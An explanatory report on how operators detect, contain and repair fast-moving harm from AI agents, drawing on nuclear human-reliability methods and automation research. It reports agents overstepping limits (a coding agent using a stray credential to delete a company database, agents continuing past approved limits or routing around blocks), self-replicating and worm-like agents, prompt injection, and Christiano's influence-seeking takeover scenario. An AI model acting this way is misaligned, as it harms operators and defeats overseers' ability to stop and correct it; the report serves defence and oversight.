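# Fast-moving harm from AI systems and how operators can respond in time

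## What fast-moving harm is and what a response consists of

Fast-moving harm from an AI system is damage that is complete, or has spread too widely to reverse, before the people responsible for the system understand what it is doing. The system may delete records, spend money, break into computers or set off failures in other software in the time a person needs to wake up, log in and read the first error message. Preparing for such events is part of incident response, in which computer-security teams plan how to detect problems, stop them and recover. This preparation also draws on older industries, especially nuclear power, where regulators study how well control-panel operators handle faults that require a quick response.

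Most of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person approving each. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but when an agent issues a wrong refund, the money has already moved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, explains that failures of agents can do more harm than failures of other AI systems because people have "fewer chances to intervene".

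A hypothetical online shoe shop runs an AI agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an AI system and is responsible for what it does. An AI company, the developer, built the language model inside the agent. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, makes the same distinction using an insurer whose customer-service chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is what she calls the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

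At one in the morning the payment company's confirmations start to arrive late. The agent treats a refund without a confirmation as unpaid, and pays it again. Ten copies of the agent are at work, each issues a refund every thirty seconds, and the average refund is £50, so the shop is losing £1,000 a minute. Somebody's phone rings. That person is the responder: whoever must act when something goes wrong, and who may not have built or supervised the system. Suppose she looks after the shop's website and has never worked on the agent. She needs its operational context, which means its task, its permissions, its connections, its normal behaviour and what stopping it would break:

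- The agent settles complaints about late, damaged and returned shoes. Its written instructions allow it refunds of up to £200.
- Its credential for the payment company (a credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a computer service) has no £200 ceiling. It permits refunds of any size on any order. The agent can also edit order records and send email in the shop's name.
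- It reads customers' messages, the order database and the payment company's confirmations. The warehouse software reads the order records that the agent edits.
- On an ordinary night it issues about 60 refunds. On the night after a sale it issues about 400.
- If it stops, customers wait until morning, which is tolerable. But it also cancels unwanted orders before the vans load at five, and a refund that it has paid but not yet recorded will look unpaid to whoever takes over.

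Without the list, she can easily make a mistake. She might see payment errors and restart the service that delivers the confirmations, which gives the agent more refunds to repeat while the service is down. She also cannot count on finding the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the AI agent ecosystem as generally lacking transparency and standardised safety practices.

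### The four parts of response time

Response time runs from the start of harm to its end and has four parts: detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. On the night in question, they might go like this.

| Part | What happens at the shop | Minutes | Loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Nobody notices until the bank sends a fraud alert | 15 | £15,000 |
| Understanding | The responder works out that the agent is repeating refunds | 20 | £35,000 |
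| Deciding | She looks for someone with the authority to stop it | 8 | £43,000 |
| Acting | She finds the right control and uses it | 2 | £45,000 |

A delay can arise in any row. Detection is slow when nobody measures the right thing. Microsoft's security team warns in its guidance on AI incidents that a gap in a content filter can let out thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first, and that organisations without suitable monitoring may learn of the problem from customers or social media. Understanding is slow because an AI model may respond differently to the same input the next day, whereas with ordinary software a responder can replay the input and watch the fault recur.

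Deciding whether to stop a system takes time because stopping has downsides too. A false stop is a halt ordered when no serious harm is under way, and a responder who once caused one may hesitate the next time. Microsoft advises that raising an alarm unnecessarily does little harm, while raising it late can do a great deal. That seems right for waking a manager, but less so for stopping the system, which could itself do damage in a hospital or a power grid.

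Acting can also be slow. The responder may stop one copy of the system and leave nine running, or lack the password for the control she needs. A kill switch is any prepared means by which an authorised person or program can stop an AI system quickly. It shortens only this part of the response. At the shoe shop, a perfect kill switch would have saved less than two minutes out of 45.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same four parts to estimate how often plant staff will fail at a task. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) defines detection as noticing cues or gathering information, understanding as fitting that information to one's mental picture of the plant, decisionmaking as choosing and adapting a plan, and action execution as carrying out the plan. It adds a fifth function, coordination between teams,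 for tasks that require several groups to work together, as the shop and the payment company may have to. A failure in any one of these functions is enough to make the response fail.

An earlier edition under the same title, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), sets out the arithmetic. Each later part assumes that the earlier ones went right: the chance of a wrong decision is the chance of deciding wrongly after a correct diagnosis. The chance of a mistake somewhere is therefore one minus the product of the chances of getting each part right. If the responder has a 5% chance of failing at each of the four, she fails overall about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Xing and colleagues then bring in the chance that a faultless response still takes longer than the time available. With Pc for the chance of a mistake and Pt for the chance of running out of time, the total is

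P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

If Pt is 20%, the total rises to about 35%. These percentages are made up for the shop, and the NRC's error rates probably don't apply there, since nuclear crews train on simulators and follow written procedures. The structure still applies, because a responder in the shop can also fail by being wrong or by being late, and drills that fix one problem may not fix the other.

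### Reversible harm, containment and repair

Some harm can be undone. The shop can ask customers to return duplicate refunds and will recover most of them, and it can restore a deleted order record from a backup. But if the agent emails one customer's home address to another, the shop can't undo the disclosure. Harm can also become irreversible with time. A bank that will cancel a payment at two in the morning may be unable to cancel it by six.

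Xing and colleagues set four conditions that must hold before an analyst may assume that staff will correct a failed task: there is a way back to the point of failure, a cue shows that something went wrong, somebody is responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time remains once it appears. They wrote these conditions for mistakes by plant crews, but they work well enough as a test of whether an agent's damage is reversible in practice. For example, a backup fails the test if nobody will check it before it expires.

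A quick response is of limited use where harm is irreversible, because the first wrong action may be the one that matters. Safeguards already in place help more. One is an automatic limit, a software-enforced rule that slows, caps or halts activity without waiting for a person. A cap of 100 refunds an hour would have stopped the shop's agent after five minutes and £5,000, while everyone was still asleep. It would not have stopped the agent from disclosing the home address, because that takes only one email. To prevent that, the shop would have to block the agent from sending such emails or have a person approve them first.

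Containment means keeping harm from growing or spreading, whether or not anyone knows its cause. Repair means undoing the damage and removing its cause. Microsoft tells responders to contain first and investigate in parallel. In its own work, it uses blocks and filters to reduce active harm within the first hour, takes wider measures over the next 24 hours, and then fixes the source, however long that takes. The shop can therefore cut off refunds at 1.15 without knowing about the late confirmations, which saves the £20,000 it would lose by waiting for the diagnosis.

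A successful block does not end an incident, though people often assume it does. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system that checks for an incident after every step an agent takes, separates containment, which halts the ongoing effects, from recovery, which returns the environment to a safe state. A further step then writes a rule to keep the agent's later plans from causing the same incident. Repair is harder when agents keep a memory. Suppose one copy of the refund agent has saved a note that late confirmations mean the customer is still owed money, and the other copies have read it and written notes of their own. Blocking payments leaves all those notes in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, treats blocking the event, repairing the note and repairing the note's descendants as different outcomes. Anyone who claims a wider recovery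 has to identify the descendants, test whether they still influence the agent, and disclose what remains out of reach.

Stopping a system also doesn't always put it in a safe state, in which neither the system nor anything that depends on it does further harm. If the responder halts the agent after it pays a refund but before it enters the payment in the order record, the morning shift will see the refund as unpaid and pay it a third time.

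### What AI agents add to an old problem

Automated systems acted faster than people could supervise them long before AI agents existed. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect automatically, and reactors have a rapid shutdown, because people cannot be relied on to intervene quickly enough. Speed alone therefore does not distinguish AI agents from earlier automation. An ordinary refund program is faster than any AI agent, but it performs a single task by following steps that someone wrote in advance.

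An agent chooses its own steps, so it may find a way around a block. If the responder blocks refunds to bank cards, a conventional program returns an error and stops, but an agent trying to satisfy a customer may issue gift vouchers instead, which the responder did not block. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 public reports of agents that went beyond their approved limits or tried to. In 13 of them, the agent continued when it could have stopped.

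Agents also run in many copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of doing something out of bounds during a night's work. If a hundred copies fail independently, Bouke's formula, 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ, gives a 63% chance that at least one will do so. But the copies usually share a model and tools, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may therefore fail together, though it acknowledges that evidence from deployed systems is limited. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all hundred copies go out of bounds at once, and otherwise none do. The shoe shop is in this position, which is much harder for a lone responder to handle than independent failures.

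The harm also depends on the agent's permissions, which were often granted for another purpose. The shop gave its agent the accountants' credential because it already existed. Bouke treats the chance of an out-of-bounds effect as the product of two factors, the chance that the agent attempts it and the chance that the surroundings let the attempt succeed, so halving either factor halves the overall chance. Developers largely control training and instructions, which mostly affect the attempts, while operators largely control permissions and credentials, which mostly affect whether an attempt succeeds. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings let the effect through. That share is probably inflated, since blocked attempts seldom become public reports, but it does point operators to the factor they can change themselves.

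### Accident, misuse and resistance

The refund fault is an accident. The same losses could come from misuse, for instance if a customer discovers which sentence makes the agent pay and shares it online. An outsider can also make the agent act against the shop by hiding instructions in a message or web page it will read, a technique called prompt injection. The system itself might also conceal what it does or get around the controls to avoid being stopped.

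Existing schemes each cover part of this range. Hoffmann, drawing on more than 200 cases from a public AI incident database, separates intentional from unintentional harm and argues that each mechanism needs its own remedy. That scheme has no separate category for AI systems that resist. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophes into accidental and adversarial, where the adversary is the AI system rather than a person using it. Responders have to allow for intentional harm, unintentional harm and adversarial AI systems.

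Responses to accidents and misuse differ mainly in what happens after the first block. Gruetzemacher reasons that an accident stops once someone breaks the link that keeps it going, so automatic measures with a quick reset suit it well. The shop can cut off payments, correct the rule about late confirmations and start again. A person who misuses the agent will look for another way in, so the shop has to close accounts, replace credentials and keep the evidence. Microsoft regards lists of blocked phrases as a stopgap because adversaries adapt.

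If a system resists, the responder cannot treat what it reports as proof, so she must check with the payment company that the refunds have stopped. Gruetzemacher would keep every restriction in force until such checks are complete, because lifting containment before removing the threat would leave it uncontained again.

Resistance is also the route to the gravest outcome, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level required. Bouke recounts that between May and September, leading developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents exceeded approved limits. Exceeding a limit is far short of loss of control,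 but Bouke notes that a United Nations panel called the largest case an early warning.

At 1.15 the responder does not know which of these is happening, and the categories can overlap, since an outsider may hide an instruction telling the agent to ignore a stop command. She can first have the payment company cancel the agent's credential, which stops refunds through that account whether the cause is a faulty rule, a thief or an agent that ignores her, but she needs to know the cause before she restores the agent's access.

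## How quickly harm can grow compared with how quickly people can respond

How much harm a faster response prevents depends on how the harm grows. An agent can do all its damage in one irreversible action, or do it at a steady rate, as at the shoe shop. Harm can also multiply like an infection, or cascade from one system into others that depend on it. Real incidents often combine these forms, so responding ten minutes sooner can prevent no harm in one part of an incident and a great deal in another.

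### One irreversible action

No responder can interrupt damage that a single action completes. A faster response can still reduce what the loss goes on to cause.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its customer database on 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's systems when it ran into a credential that did not match. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data.

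Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday afternoon, far too late to stop it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage, but Crane's own account differs slightly. He says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, but his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps. Computing says full recovery took two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation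 of the recovery, dated 27 April.

The nine seconds and the agent's reason for acting come from Crane's account. He also quotes a written "confession" from the agent, but a model wrote it afterwards at his request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the agent found a credential on the user's machine and that the deletion ran at once, with no way to undo it. Crane says every Railway credential had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway did not make the choice obvious.

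Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Part of the two days was probably spent finding out what had survived. Finding out sooner would have spared the rental firms much of that weekend's disruption, even though nobody could have stopped the deletion.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour window for undoing a volume deletion to commands that programs send directly. Previously, only deletions made through its website had that window. An operator with neither this delay nor a working backup may lose the data for good. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work.

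### Harm at a steady rate

Where each minute does as much damage as the last,

harm = rate × response time.

The shoe shop lost £1,000 a minute for 45 minutes, or £45,000. The loss depends only on the total time taken to detect the problem and stop it. If the bank's alert had come after 30 minutes instead of 15, and the responder, with the agent's details in front of her, had needed only 15 more, the loss would still have been £45,000. In that case, an alarm on total refunds that went off after five minutes would have cut detection time by 25 minutes and the loss by £25,000. Since every minute adds the same amount to the loss, the shop can start with whichever minutes are easiest to remove.

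Even a long incident can do little harm if the rate of harm is low. This is relevant to a disputed outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that the agent deleted and rebuilt its working environment, interrupting a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

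Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon also said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false, although several employees had told the Financial Times of one.

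The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but did not thereby deny that they were involved. An agent can choose a destructive step and be able to carry it out because someone gave it too much access. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is sensible under either explanation. If Amazon's description of the outage's scale is right, responding in one hour instead of 13 would have prevented very little harm. By contrast, at the shoe shop's rate of £60,000 an hour, a 13-hour outage would have cost £780,000.

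Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), uses much the same product to define when an AI system's mistakes are tolerable. His essay *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". No handful of decisions can do irreparable damage in such a situation, so only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano wanted to study how to give a system good objectives separately from how to prevent rare disasters.

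The formal version uses two quantities: ρ, the most harm a single decision can do, and k, the number of decisions made before the developers can train on what happened. Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before retraining, and the situation is low-stakes only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano aims to keep the system's total shortfall against a well-aligned system within a constant multiple of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions would only double that bound, so the average loss allowed per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning.

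An operator can apply the idea by letting k be the number of decisions an agent makes before someone stops it. The shop's ten copies together issue 20 refunds a minute, or 900 in 45 minutes. If the payment company enforced the £200 limit, the worst possible loss would be 900 × £200, or £180,000. But the agent's credential has no such limit, so ρ could be as large as the balance of the shop's account, and the shop is not in a low-stakes setting. PocketOS was not in one either, although k was only 1. Railway's 48-hour delay brings a deletion much closer to low stakes, because a single command no longer destroys anything immediately.

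### Harm that multiplies

Some harm produces more of itself. An infected computer infects others, or one agent's false note leads other agents to write false notes. If the amount doubles at regular intervals,

harm = starting amount × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose an attack begins with ten machines and doubles every 30 minutes. The table sets it beside the shop's steady loss.

| Response time | Refunds at £1,000 a minute | Machines, doubling every 30 minutes |
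|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | £30,000 | 20 |
| 1 hour | £60,000 | 40 |
| 2 hours | £120,000 | 160 |
| 4 hours | £240,000 | 2,560 |

Responding in two hours instead of four halves the refund loss, but it cuts the number of affected machines from 2,560 to 160. That number doubles every half hour, so the first half hour adds 10 machines and the last adds 1,280. Slowing the spread works as well as responding faster, because the growth depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time. If the number doubled every hour instead, a four-hour response would also end with 160 machines. An operator that cannot wake people any faster may still be able to slow the spread by separating its networks.

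Partial containment helps much less when harm grows exponentially than when it accumulates at a steady rate. The shop's responder cuts the loss by nine-tenths if she blocks nine of ten copies of the refund agent, for as long as the block holds. But if a team cleans all but one of the 2,560 machines, the one it missed can bring the total back to 2,560 in five hours and 40 minutes.

Slammer, which spread in January 2003, was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. For an earlier worm, Code Red, doubling took about 37 minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. If the doubling time stayed constant, growth from one machine to that number would take about two minutes and 20 seconds at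 Slammer's initial rate and ten hours at Code Red's.

In fact, Slammer took about ten minutes to reach more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Its spread slowed because its copies clogged the network connections they needed and fewer uninfected machines remained. Every multiplying harm eventually slows for reasons like these, so the formula describes only the early stage, when a response can prevent the most harm.

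Many sites began to filter out Slammer's traffic within an hour. Code Red doubled fewer than two times in an hour, so filtering that quickly could have helped a great deal against it. Against Slammer, the filters relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to filter, because it used a network channel that few critical services needed. If it had used the channel for web traffic, the filters might have done more damage than the worm.

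### Cascades through connected systems

A cascade begins when one system's failure spoils what another system depends on. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly marks 300 orders as cancelled at one in the morning. The warehouse software reads those records, but nothing goes wrong in the warehouse until the vans load at five. Correcting the records at 4.55 would save every delivery, but ten minutes later it would be too late to save any. Harm in a cascade often arrives in jumps like this, so how much a minute's delay matters depends on which deadline comes next. Responders need to know how the systems are connected to know those deadlines.

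In the simplest model, each failure causes b further failures on average. If b is below one, the cascade dies out, and the expected total, counting the first failure, is 1/(1 − b), or two failures when b is 0.5 and ten when b is 0.9. If b is above one, the cascade can go on until it runs out of connected systems. An operator who lowers b from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore prevents eight failures out of ten on average, so cutting connections may achieve more than repairing failed systems one at a time.

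Ordinary software already fails in this way. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) also describes a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. The Slammer worm carried no destructive code, but it overloaded networks and database servers, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Failures can also reinforce one another. In the flash crash of 2010, automated selling helped drive prices down, and falling prices set off more selling.

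### Autonomous cyberattacks and agents that copy themselves

Two of the catastrophic scenarios that researchers discuss involve harm that multiplies. In one, an AI system attacks computers without a person directing each step. An ordinary worm exploits weaknesses its author chose in advance, so patching them stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each computer it encounters. Anyone can download the model, and it runs on computers the worm has already taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and no AI company can stop the worm by refusing its requests.

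The researchers ran the worm on a network of Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices, where it spread through weaknesses common in corporate networks. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but how quickly such a worm would spread through actively defended networks is conjecture. It would probably be far slower than Slammer, whose whole attack fit in one 404-byte message and required no reasoning. The best-known case of AI agents attacking a real company happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

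In the other scenario, agents copy themselves from computer to computer on their own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Palisade Research, tested whether agents are technically able to copy themselves. An agent had to break into a machine through a flaw in a web application, extract credentials, and start a working copy of a model there with the same instructions. Qwen3.6-27B, a small downloadable model, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one run it passed through four machines on three continents, exploiting a different weakness each time.

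Palisade Research also reports success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4, but those models were copying a Qwen model and had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that success rose from 6% to 81% in a year, but the 81% measures how well Opus installs a Qwen model. That copy would have Qwen's lower success rate at the next machine.

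Live in the Future puts the time for each successful copy at about 50 minutes. If every copy made another every 50 minutes, one agent would become 1,024 in eight hours and 20 minutes. If only a third of attempts succeed and failures take just as long, the expected number is about 18. Both calculations assume an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines powerful enough to run the model.

The least certain part is why an agent would start replicating. Palisade acknowledges that current systems may lack a persistent motivation to replicate, although some have attempted it in controlled evaluations. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use agents to automate known techniques. Whether an agent or a criminal started the replication matters less to responders at first, because the copies multiply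 at the same rate either way.

### Failing infrastructure and military escalation

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) makes the best-known argument that cascading failures of automated systems could be beyond recovery. In its account, developers train AI systems by searching through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to be given more influence. Early on, such systems would mostly be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, such as when an automated company disappeared with its investors' money. People would fix these failures as they arose, and if they did so well, they might never see a medium-sized disaster that prompted a serious response.

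In Christiano's scenario, society comes to depend on automation until it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. He expects the breakdown to come at a moment of weakness such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail. Their failures worsen the disruption and expose other systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Influence-seeking systems would also have less reason to keep behaving well, because they would then gain more by positioning themselves for the aftermath.

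This argument combines two claims, one that systems fail together under unfamiliar conditions and one that systems seek influence. The first doesn't require hidden motives, and the outages above give it some support. Gruetzemacher describes a similar accident, in which groups of AI systems compete for energy or financial liquidity and exhaust it before people can intervene. On its own, the first claim predicts a severe breakdown after which people rebuild. In Christiano's version, the breakdown is permanent because people would afterwards face capable, influence-seeking systems that they could not remove.

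That second claim is conjecture, and Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for fear, he says, is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But he finds it reassuring that developers change systems gradually and might instil roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to fake having them. In the comments, he wrote that he expected people, on balance, to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same discussion that a world only partly under human control would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the rest, and people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

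Military escalation between automated systems would be a two-sided cascade. Two countries might let software respond to a suspected attack within a second, with each side's software treating the other's response as a new attack. If a commander needed five minutes to understand the first alarm, the systems would have exchanged about 300 responses by then. Christiano briefly discusses military control, but his example is of forces ignoring their leaders' orders.

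The mechanism is plausible, but it is conjecture that armed forces would connect their systems this way or that the software would respond so aggressively. If language models escalated in a simulated war game, that would show a tendency to escalate, but not what would happen when commanders and deliberate delays could slow the escalation. Financial markets are analogous, except that an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, while nobody has that power over two opposing armies.

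### How far friction slows the harm

Much of the world is slow to change, which makes all of these scenarios look less alarming. A responder may well have hours when the formulas suggest minutes. Attackers run out of vulnerable machines, and copies of large models need expensive hardware. Banks can cancel some payments for hours after a customer orders them, and warehouses don't load their vans until morning. Slammer slowed because it filled the networks it depended on, and Palisade's agents often failed to copy themselves. Railway turned out to have another copy of the data.

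But friction does not always slow harm soon enough. The Slammer worm reached most of its targets within ten minutes despite it. Friction also slows the people who respond. Crane waited more than 30 hours for an answer about damage that took nine seconds. Operators also adopt agents partly to remove delays, and each approval they drop to save staff time would also have delayed a mistaken refund or deletion.

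*Low stakes alignment* also gives a reason not to rely on slowness. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. He develops the point in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, arguing that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems would make the world harder for people to follow, especially once AI also takes over the work of adapting AI to new tasks.

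A 48-hour delay on deletions saves a database only if, within those 48 hours, somebody notices the pending deletion and knows that the business needs the data.

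## Why responders without context act late or make things worse

A responder who does not know a system may take so long to understand it that the damage is complete before she acts, or she may act quickly on a mistaken belief and add to the damage. The classic explanation of how automation puts people in this position is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argued that engineers automate industrial plants partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave the staff whatever tasks nobody has worked out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

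If the automation rarely fails, people rarely practise taking over. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most training. The shoe shop has the same problem if its agent has run for six months without trouble. The response can then be late or harmful for several reasons, which lead to different errors.

### No picture of normal behaviour

Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had already made predictions and decisions they would use later. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information.

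Spending half an hour learning how the refund agent normally behaves would cost the shop £30,000, but skipping this step is risky too. By 1.15 the agent has issued 300 refunds, which is five times the total for an ordinary night but fewer than the shop expects on the night after a sale. If the responder doesn't know whether there has been a sale, she can't tell from that total whether anything is wrong. She may dismiss a real fault as a busy night, or stop an agent that is working correctly. The sign of this problem is people messaging one another to ask what is usual while the loss grows.

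Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed describes an autopilot that applies more and more rudder to hold a faulty aircraft on course. When the autopilot reaches its limit, it disconnects and the aircraft suddenly veers. Reed, who coordinates incident response at Chime, sees a similar effect when software automatically adds servers to cope with a problem. At the shoe shop, the fault is hard to see because a customer who receives the same refund twice has little reason to complain.

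### Experiments on people out of the loop

Researchers describe people who watch an automated system without running it as "out of the loop". In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how well such people take over. Participants kept varying amounts of control over a navigation task while getting help from an expert system, an older kind of AI that gives advice in a narrow field. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the task to passively receiving results.

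A meta-analysis from 2014 put this result on a common scale with 17 other experiments. It ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then calculated how closely the outcomes followed that ranking. A score of +1 means that the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness. The averages across experiments were weaker:

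| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked and hurt them once it failed, though only five of the nine experiments on failure found that harm. Three found practically no effect, and in one, people coped better after more automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, 30 people worked through simulations in which the automation failed several times, and more automation went with better awareness.

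The harm seemed greatest when automation chose what to do rather than only analysing information. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. This is weak evidence, because only two of the six measured performance after a failure. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for anyone supervising AI agents, which both choose actions and carry them out.

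Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning find the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. I would add only that the task differed too.

The people in these experiments had to do the automated task by hand, whereas the shop's responder only has to stop the refunds, not answer customers at one in the morning.

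### Skills that fade or never form

Bainbridge wrote that an experienced plant worker brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and keeps correcting. An experienced worker who has only watched for a long time may be inexperienced again. If he intervenes and the readings move the wrong way, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. The equivalent in a software incident is a burst of restarts and reversals, each made in response to the one before.

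Knowledge also fades, and Bainbridge worried that later operators would never acquire it. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch the process to manual.

Programmers who rely on AI tools may resemble those successors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those without it, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish significantly sooner. In screen recordings, lower scores were associated with delegating the work to the AI, while engineers who stayed engaged with the work still learned. But the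 engineers chose how to work, so the recordings don't establish that delegation caused the lower scores.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The study had only 55 students, and the AI group spent about half as long with the code on one task, which may explain part of the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

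Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers Contractor and Reyes (2026), who found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants. People who used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains after access ended. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

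None of these trials tested people during an incident, and recalling a line of code is very different from diagnosing a fault. But the results give operators reason to doubt that someone who used AI to write code can explain it at one in the morning.

Reed describes one such incident, from a collection of stories that people in his field share. A company had two services that did the same job, one written in Java and one in Go, and the Go version was leaving some data unlabelled. The team knew little Go, and the person who wrote the service had left, so they asked an AI tool to translate the missing part from Java. They forgot to ask for tests and struggled to review the new code, which then caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the whole affair two to three times longer, though he says he can't prove it. He also thinks that if the team had mentioned it was using AI, the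 incident's coordinator would probably have found someone who knew Go.

### Long quiet periods and floods of alarms

According to the research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that monitoring requires alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making people write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

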